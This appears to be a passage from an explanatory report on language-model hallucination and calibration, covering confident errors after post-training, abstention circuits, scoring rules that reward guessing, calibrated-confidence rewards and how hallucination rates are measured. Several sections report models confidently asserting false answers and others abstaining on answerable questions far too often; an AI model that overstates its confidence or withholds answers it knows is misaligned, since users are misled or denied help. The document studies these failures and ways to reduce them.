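The prompt in the Alice and Bob test says that Alice is the smarter of the two, that Bob only needs to pass, and that guessing is better than leaving a blank, so a wrong answer may be a reasonable prediction of what Bob would write. The child's request has no such character and also produced confident errors, so this weakness doesn't refute the finding. Simhi and colleagues found similar certainty levels in Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, but tested no larger ones.

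### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 charts showed that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers could have this effect. In the earlier example of a surname whose bearers are 70% French and 30% Belgian, always answering "French" is right more often than sampling the two answers in those proportions. Training that rewards only correctness therefore pushes the probability of "French" towards 100%, although that answer is wrong for 30% of these people.

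In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the change in five pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They asked 22,267 factual questions, using greedy decoding. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and counted an error as confident if this mean was at least 95%.

The last two columns of this table, calculated from their counts, give the share of confident answers that were wrong.

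| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Post-training increased the number of confident errors by a factor of 10 to 35. It also made the models confident about more of their right answers, so the raw counts exaggerate the problem. A better measure is the share of confident answers that are wrong. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives a probability of 95% or more. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did.

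Some of the change may come from measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Chatbots tend to answer in sentences, and many of the words in a sentence are easy to predict. If five tokens have a probability of almost 100% and the one that contains the answer has 75%, the geometric mean is 95.3%, so a wrong answer counts as a confident error.

To check whether the chat format was responsible, Huang and colleagues gave three of the post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models. The post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, but their table doesn't support that. With bare prompts, about half of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for the Llama model. Some counts also differ between tables. Qwen3-8B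 has 1,768 confident errors in the chat format in one table and 924 in another. The increase appears in every model, but its size is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues also sampled ten new answers to each question on which a post-trained model had made a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, all ten repeated the same false answer. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which removes every alternative to a token with a probability of 90% or more, so agreement was already likely. Semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones.

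A developer can recalibrate a confidence score after training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues did this for the post-trained Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They asked the model whether each of its answers was true, compared the logits of "True" and "False", and used 500 trivia questions to convert the difference into a probability that the answer was right. The system then released only answers whose probability was above a threshold, set at either 65% or 85%. Across both settings, it answered 20.2% of new trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

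This kind of recalibration changes each answer's score but not the order of the answers, so a false answer that scored higher than a true one still does. Terven and colleagues got better results by training a separate scorer on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. With this scorer, the system answered 30.9% of the questions and was wrong on 14.5% of those. But on a second set of questions, under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes, it did worse than a system that always abstained.

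### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) extends this to models that can only be sampled. The right answer may not be among the samples, so the set can include an extra label, "everything else", which covers every answer the model hasn't given.

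To decide when to include it, they use the Good-Turing method to estimate the missing mass of the model's own answers, counting the meanings that appear exactly once. They also derive an estimate of how much one more sample would lower this missing mass:

2 × (number of meanings that appear exactly twice) ÷ (number of samples)²

With two such meanings in ten samples, the result is 4 percentage points. The program stops sampling when the expected gain becomes too small. It then gives every candidate a score:

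score of a sampled answer = 1 − its estimated probability

score of "everything else" = 2 − estimated missing mass

The threshold comes from calibration questions with known answers. For each question, the program records the score of the right answer, or of "everything else" if the right answer never came up. For 95% coverage, the threshold is roughly the 95th percentile of these scores. The set for a new question contains every candidate that scores at or below the threshold.

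The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. It does require the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they behave like draws from one source in random order. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if a developer calibrates on trivia questions and then uses the model to answer questions from lawyers.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about capitals and 20% are about birthdays. If the sets always contain the right capital but contain the right birthday only half the time, overall coverage is still 90%. Terven and colleagues point out a similar problem with conformal methods that abstain. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong gives a wrong answer to only 5% of all questions.

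Stable errors can make the guarantee useless without breaking it. When every sample gives the same false answer, no meaning appears just once, so the estimated missing mass is zero and "everything else" gets a score of 2. If this happens on clearly more than 5% of the calibration questions, the threshold for 95% coverage rises to 2. Every set then includes "everything else", so it contains the right answer only because it excludes nothing.

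This problem was limited in tests with two older open models, LLaMA-3 8B and Mixtral-8x7B. On school mathematics problems at 95% coverage, Noorani and colleagues had to include "everything else" in 16% of sets. With a similar number of samples, two earlier conformal methods, which they adapted to use the same label, needed it in 70% and 61% of sets.

### Inside the choice to answer or abstain

A fluent assertion requires a model to begin an answer instead of a refusal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this choice just before the model writes its first token. They listed tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" and computed

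margin = highest logit of any other token − highest logit of an abstention token

A positive margin means the most likely first token begins an answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The study tested ten post-trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that included some with no definite answer and some whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. The models' internal state therefore held information about which questions were unanswerable, but often too little of it reached the output to make them abstain.

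To find which parts of the network were involved, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the many components whose contributions sum to the final hidden state. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate. They counted a component as part of the "circuit" if its gate resisted this pressure. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

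Components that favour answering were more common in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining came later. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues conclude that the abstaining components often fail to overcome a preference for answering that has already built up.

Removing the components labelled as favouring an answer made models abstain less, not more, which complicates this account. It switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The researchers explain that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The labels reflect how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, rather than simply whether it pushes the model towards answering.

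Strengthening the components that favour abstaining mostly replaced one kind of error with another. With these components at up to three times their normal strength, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. A small classifier that used the circuit's individual contributions did better, reducing wrongly declined questions to 12.7% and raising the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points. In the same comparison, semantic entropy was barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.53.

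Huang and colleagues studied Mistral-7B with a different method, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For confident errors, the wrong token's lead stayed near zero until roughly the last 15% of the layers and then grew sharply. Confident right answers followed almost the same course, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states give no early warning. The method doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it detects only what a layer would predict as the next token. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained could use any pattern in the hidden state, and they did find differences between right answers and stable errors in other models.

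Earlier studies cited by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found circuits that recognise entities and cause hallucinations when they misfire. These findings are closer to the birthday problem than the commit-abstain experiments are, because a stranger's birthday has a definite answer that the model lacks, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

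## What training and scoring choices can change

Strengthening the parts of a network that favour abstaining made models withhold right answers along with wrong ones. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the training loss or how they score a model's answers.

### Dropping the examples a model predicts worst

The cross-entropy loss heavily penalises a model for giving a training text too little probability, so the model can't ignore any example, even a bad one. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) studied this effect in headline generation in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news texts and their headlines, and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the text. For example, one text reported that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and its headline added that this would happen on Thursday.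 A model that learns to give such headlines a high probability also learns to add days of the week to headlines for other stories, where it has to guess the day.

The titles with added facts were harder to predict, with an average loss of 34.3 compared with 20.5 for the others, and over 80% of titles with a loss above 40 contained an added fact. Kang and Hashimoto therefore proposed loss truncation, which changes training, not decoding. The method first trains the model on all the examples so that it learns fluent language. It then records the losses on the last 10,000 examples and skips any example whose loss would be in the top fraction c of those losses.

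Their justification uses a different measure of how far a model is from human writing. Suppose a judge sees texts that come equally often from the model and from people. If the best possible judge gets the source of a share e of them wrong, the total variation distance is 1 − 2e. A few bad examples can change this distance only slightly, but it is hard to minimise directly. A known inequality links it to the divergence D that training does minimise:

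distance² ≤ D ÷ 2

Kang and Hashimoto prove a version for training that skips a share c of the data, where D′ is the divergence from the remaining data:

distance² ≤ D′ ÷ 2 + 2c + c²

Suppose a model reproduces 99% of human titles perfectly and gives the other 1% zero probability. The true distance is 0.01, but D is infinite, so the first inequality gives no limit. The second limits the distance to about 0.14.

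Kang and Hashimoto report that people rated headlines produced with loss truncation as more factually accurate than those from other methods, and as accurate as the human titles. The method suits headlines because a high loss on a headline usually means it contains an unsupported fact. In general web text, a high loss may just as well mean the text contains a true fact that appears only once, such as a birthday in an obituary, and skipping it would keep the model from learning that fact. Loss truncation would also keep a myth that most passages repeat, because its loss is low.

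### New facts and more data

Developers could instead try to fill gaps in a model's knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied fine-tuning on facts new to the model. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that hallucinations can become rarer at first and then more common. One plausible reason is that each such example rewards the model for giving a specific answer it had no basis for, so it may learn to give baseless answers to other questions too. Forgetting may also contribute, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes an equation for forgetting.

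More pretraining data reduces the missing mass, but slowly. Suppose the r-th most mentioned person gets a share of mentions proportional to 1 ÷ r^1.25. The missing mass then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.2), where N is the number of mentions in the training text. If it is 20% now, ten times as much text would reduce it to 12.6%, a hundred times to 8%, and a thousand times to 5%. The exponent of 1.25 is only an assumption, and a larger one would give a faster decline. But the missing mass never reaches zero as long as there are always more people to mention.

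A larger network may retain more of the facts in its training text, but it doesn't add any to that text. Kalai and colleagues point out that neither scale nor web search can supply an answer nobody has published, such as an unlisted birthday. A model asked for one can only guess or abstain, so it matters how developers score an abstention.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while one that abstains scores zero.

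Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any question with a finite list of possible answers, provided the grader accepts at least one of them and never accepts an abstention. Someone who is unsure which answers the grader accepts can give each one a probability of being accepted. These probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance is.

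The result doesn't apply when "I don't know" is the right answer. In one question from a benchmark on social bias, the text says only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing, and the correct answer to who planted the bomb is that it's unknown. Such questions are uncommon in the best-known tests, and of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

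A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They asked the questions once without mentioning the scoring, and once telling the models that only right answers earned credit and that they should therefore make their best guess.

| Model | Scoring rule in the question | Right | Wrong | No answer |
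|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models had a reason to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its earlier deficit therefore came from abstaining. It had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong, since only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were correct.

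Kalai and colleagues argue that such rankings also shape the models, since developers choose data and training methods by their effect on benchmark scores. They don't measure this influence. Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence, because the model learns from the score itself. In an early experiment, Terven and colleagues trained some models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and others with a reward that penalised mistakes. They then tested all the models under a rule that penalises mistakes and gives zero for abstaining. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B averaged −0.13 after the first kind of training and +0.03 after the second. All three models tested scored higher after the second kind, on both sets of questions. Some advantage was to be expected, since the second kind of training used the same rule as the test.

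### The threshold rule

A penalty for errors can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, one sets the penalty to L = t ÷ (1 − t). Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t then gives

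p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

and this is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The last column of this table shows the expected score of an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

A grader can create the same incentive without negative points by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. If t is 0.75, a model does best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues used this version in most of their tests because it is easier to understand.

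Penalties for errors are an old idea in both exams and computer science. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of including the penalty in the question, and they call such a question an open rubric. No single penalty suits every use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift. With the penalty stated, the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain where errors are dangerous. Stating the penalty also removes the conflict between accuracy and caution in the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini.

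The rule depends on the model estimating p well. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to each answer in a group, but only 70% of them are right. With a penalty of 9, it will give them all and lose an average of 2 points on each. A penalty gives a developer a reason to fix this overconfidence, but it doesn't identify which of the model's confident answers are false.

### Four models and a consistency check

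Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

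The table shows average scores per question at penalties of 0 and 1, with and without the rule stated in the question. A score at penalty 0 is the share of right answers.

| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
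| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the questions didn't state a rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns. Errors fell from about 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost, so it improves all four models' scores once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point.

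Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited most when there was no penalty. It had declined to answer about a third of the questions when no rule was stated, and some of the guesses it had withheld were right.

When the rule was stated, the check raised all the scores in the table, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would consistently encourage developers to adopt it. The evidence for this is weaker at penalty 0, where abstaining makes no sense. There, the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy slightly but did not involve abstaining.

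They also tested penalties of 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them all. The check can't fully solve this problem, because it misses stable errors. Judging by the rounded scores in the table, at a penalty of 3 and with no rule stated, it would lift only Gemini 3 Pro clearly above zero.

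### Rewarding an honest estimate

Developers can also train a model to write down how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a number q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

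p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the answer's chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60% confidence, and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

Some rules for grading probabilities would reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. If the penalty were the logarithmic loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence estimate would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer the model was sure was false, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that a penalty with a suitable upper limit avoids this problem.

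The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers.

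| Training | Right, same task | Calibration error, same task | Right, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and honest estimates | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

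The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On other tasks, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than the base model's, while the combined reward halved the base model's error. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large, since it means the stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average.

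The share of wrong answers hardly changed, and 38% of answers on the training task were still wrong. The improvement was in the confidence score given with each answer, which helps only if a person or a program uses it to decide which answers to trust. The comparison with the model trained on the ordinary reward is also somewhat uneven, because that model was not trained to state its confidence.

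In a variant of the method for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried using the threshold rule as a reward. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and deducted t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, when errors carried no penalty.

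Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. Large penalties may also have contributed. The penalty is 99 points at t = 0.99, and its average over all thresholds is infinite. A model that hasn't learned to use the stated threshold would therefore do best by abstaining on almost everything.

Their second method averages over the thresholds within the reward formula itself. The model states a confidence q, and its reward is the average, over all thresholds t, of what it would earn by answering only when t is below q. With the points rescaled so that no penalty exceeds 1, this average is c − (q − c)², the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. The Brier score can therefore be understood as combining the model's results across all penalties.

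This version worked much better. Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. The model solved 39.5% of them, compared with 36.1% after training with the ordinary reward. If it withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 78% of problems, up from 39%.

They then tested the same model on SimpleQA, without further training, to see whether the skill carried over from mathematics to facts. The calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which they describe as comparable with much larger models. But the model knew the answer to only 5.8% of the questions, so always claiming 50% confidence would have given an error of about 0.44. With a cut-off at 50%, the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions, whereas always abstaining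 would have been correct on 94%. Some of the skill did carry over, because right answers got a higher stated confidence than wrong ones about 70% of the time, up from 56%, but the model was still far too confident overall.

### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Many users and companies can't retrain the models they use. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a prompt alone can do. The prompt asks the model for an answer and its confidence, and tells it that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring, answering beats "I don't know" on average only when the chance of being right is above 70%, because at 70% the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

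Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

| Model | Answered, plain question | Wrong among answers | Answered, I-CALM | Wrong among answers | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53% | 56% | 36% | 81% |
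| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44% | 71% | 32% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 68% | 45% | 52% | 81% |

GPT-5 mini withheld about four wrong answers for every right one. If it had withheld answers at random, the ratio would have been 1.2 to 1. Still, none of the three models met the standard in its prompt, which was to give only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right. If a model met that standard, no more than 30% of its answers would be expected to be wrong.

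Simply telling a model it could say "I don't know" had erratic effects. GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions and kept fewer than half of its right answers, and Llama 3 8B abstained on nearly every question.

Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a simple cut-off on the model's stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same number of questions. They measured quality as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and report an average improvement of 28.7% over the strongest alternative. By this measure, the prompt was 78% better for Llama 3 8B and 16% better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

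Without the payoffs in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Without the request for its confidence, it answered only 25%, and many of the answers it withheld were right. Removing the principles raised the error rate from 36% to 42%.

The models probably don't weigh the payoffs as a rational test-taker would. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 left GPT-5 mini's error rate at about 42%, although answering was then worthwhile only if the answer was more than 99% likely to be right. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, answering was never worthwhile. The prompt made GPT-5 mini more cautious, but it still gave about two thirds of its right answers.

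The prompt's effect carried over to other questions. Zong and colleagues tested five models on three sets of factual questions. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the full prompt balanced withholding errors and keeping right answers better than versions that lacked the principles or the reward for abstaining. On PopQA, it reduced errors more for obscure subjects than for popular ones.

### Training the model or checking its answers

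Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer for Qwen3-14B, which did better on trivia questions than a recalibrated confidence score. They also compared it with training the model itself by reinforcement learning that penalised errors. That training hadn't included the test thresholds of 65% and 85%. The table gives averages over the two thresholds and, for reinforcement learning, shows the best of four versions. The column of right answers is a share of all trivia questions, calculated from the other two trivia columns.

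| Method | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong among answers | Trivia: right answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 22% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 16% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Separate scorer | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

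Reinforcement learning roughly halved the error rate on trivia, but it also cut the number of right answers by more than half. The scorer kept more right answers and released fewer wrong ones. It also trained faster, with three runs taking 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

On NQ-Open, the second set of questions, the scorer and all the other methods did worse than always abstaining. Some correct answers were marked wrong because the grading program accepted only exact matches with its list of answers. In a check of 150 selected responses, 40 of those it had marked wrong were right. After the researchers corrected the cases they had checked, the scorer's result was still slightly below zero.

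The stated threshold also had little effect on the trained model. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, much as in the failed experiment by Wu and colleagues. Terven and colleagues identify one obstacle in the training method, which compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others' average. Under their scoring rule, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t, where t is the threshold. If all the responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. The threshold therefore affects what the model learns only when some of its responses are abstentions.

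These results leave open whether reinforcement learning can teach abstention. The differences between the four versions were inconsistent across repeated runs, and the training was short. Terven and colleagues also note that other researchers have reported success with a different reward and training setup.

### Whether abstaining makes a model less useful

An obvious objection to all these methods is that people who ask questions want answers. Even a careful model withholds some right answers, and someone with a low-stakes question might prefer a guess.

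Zong and colleagues reply that answering fewer questions is not bad in itself, because the user loses nothing when a withheld answer would have been wrong. The real failure, they argue, is abstaining indiscriminately. This reply is sound but incomplete, because every method tested here also withheld right answers. Grok 4 lost about a quarter of its right answers with the consistency check, and GPT-5 mini lost about a fifth with I-CALM. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse an error is than a missing answer, which the penalty L expresses.

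A model could also give its confidence with each answer, so that the reader loses no information. Damani and colleagues train models to do this, and Wu and colleagues extend the idea to the individual steps of a solution, so that an interface can highlight the doubtful ones. But Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer, especially from users who disregard warnings. The studies in which people trusted fluent chatbots despite their errors suggest that there are many such users.

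With an open rubric, whoever sets the penalty chooses the confidence threshold, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state one when they ask a question. In ordinary use, the developer therefore has to choose it, and a threshold that suits a medical question will be too strict for a pub quiz.

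## How to measure errors that are rare

To choose a threshold or check that one works, a developer needs to know how often a model is wrong. The developer can learn this from a published hallucination rate only if they know what total the number of wrong answers was divided by.

### Wrong answers as a share of what

Many press reports on hallucination take their figures from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups,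 the main measures are

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, which were 43% of the total. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly (86% of 43%).

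The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. The final column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

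Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate because it usually abstained when it didn't know the answer, but the answers it did give were wrong more often than those of any other model in the table. GPT-5.5 gave the most reliable answers, although it had the highest hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems that can pass a question on to a search tool. GPT-5.5 would be better for someone who simply reads the answers, at least on questions like these.

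The hallucination rate, here wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, although it still gives 20 wrong answers.

A very low rate is also easy to achieve, since a program that never answered would have a rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which wasn't among the leaders on accuracy or the index.

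### The latest results

Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test in October 2026, with 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions it had published and questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and it added new ones. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

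At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score, the new name for the index, of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If S is the net score divided by 100 and h is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is

h × (1 − S) ÷ (1 + h)

Carbon was wrong on about 5% of questions (0.11 × 0.46 ÷ 1.11), which implies an accuracy of about 59%. Claude Fable 5.1 was right more often, on 68% of questions, but its net score implies that it was wrong on 22%. Fable would score higher if a right answer earned a point and an error lost nothing, but Carbon scores higher when each error loses a point.

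Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower figure for Carbon and attributes it to an update of the benchmark on 7 November. The results may have changed that week, but it seems more likely that the figure belongs to Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 4% on 1 November. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in an earlier round. Artificial Analysis did list 22% for a version of Grok 4.20, but as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

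The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. The article bases this claim on the net score, which combines knowledge with caution, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

### Hard questions and everyday use

Even with the right denominator, these figures don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user. The questions are chosen to be hard, because a test on which every model scored 99% would be useless for ranking them. Artificial Analysis wants questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and it tries each one on models from several companies to make sure the set is hard enough.

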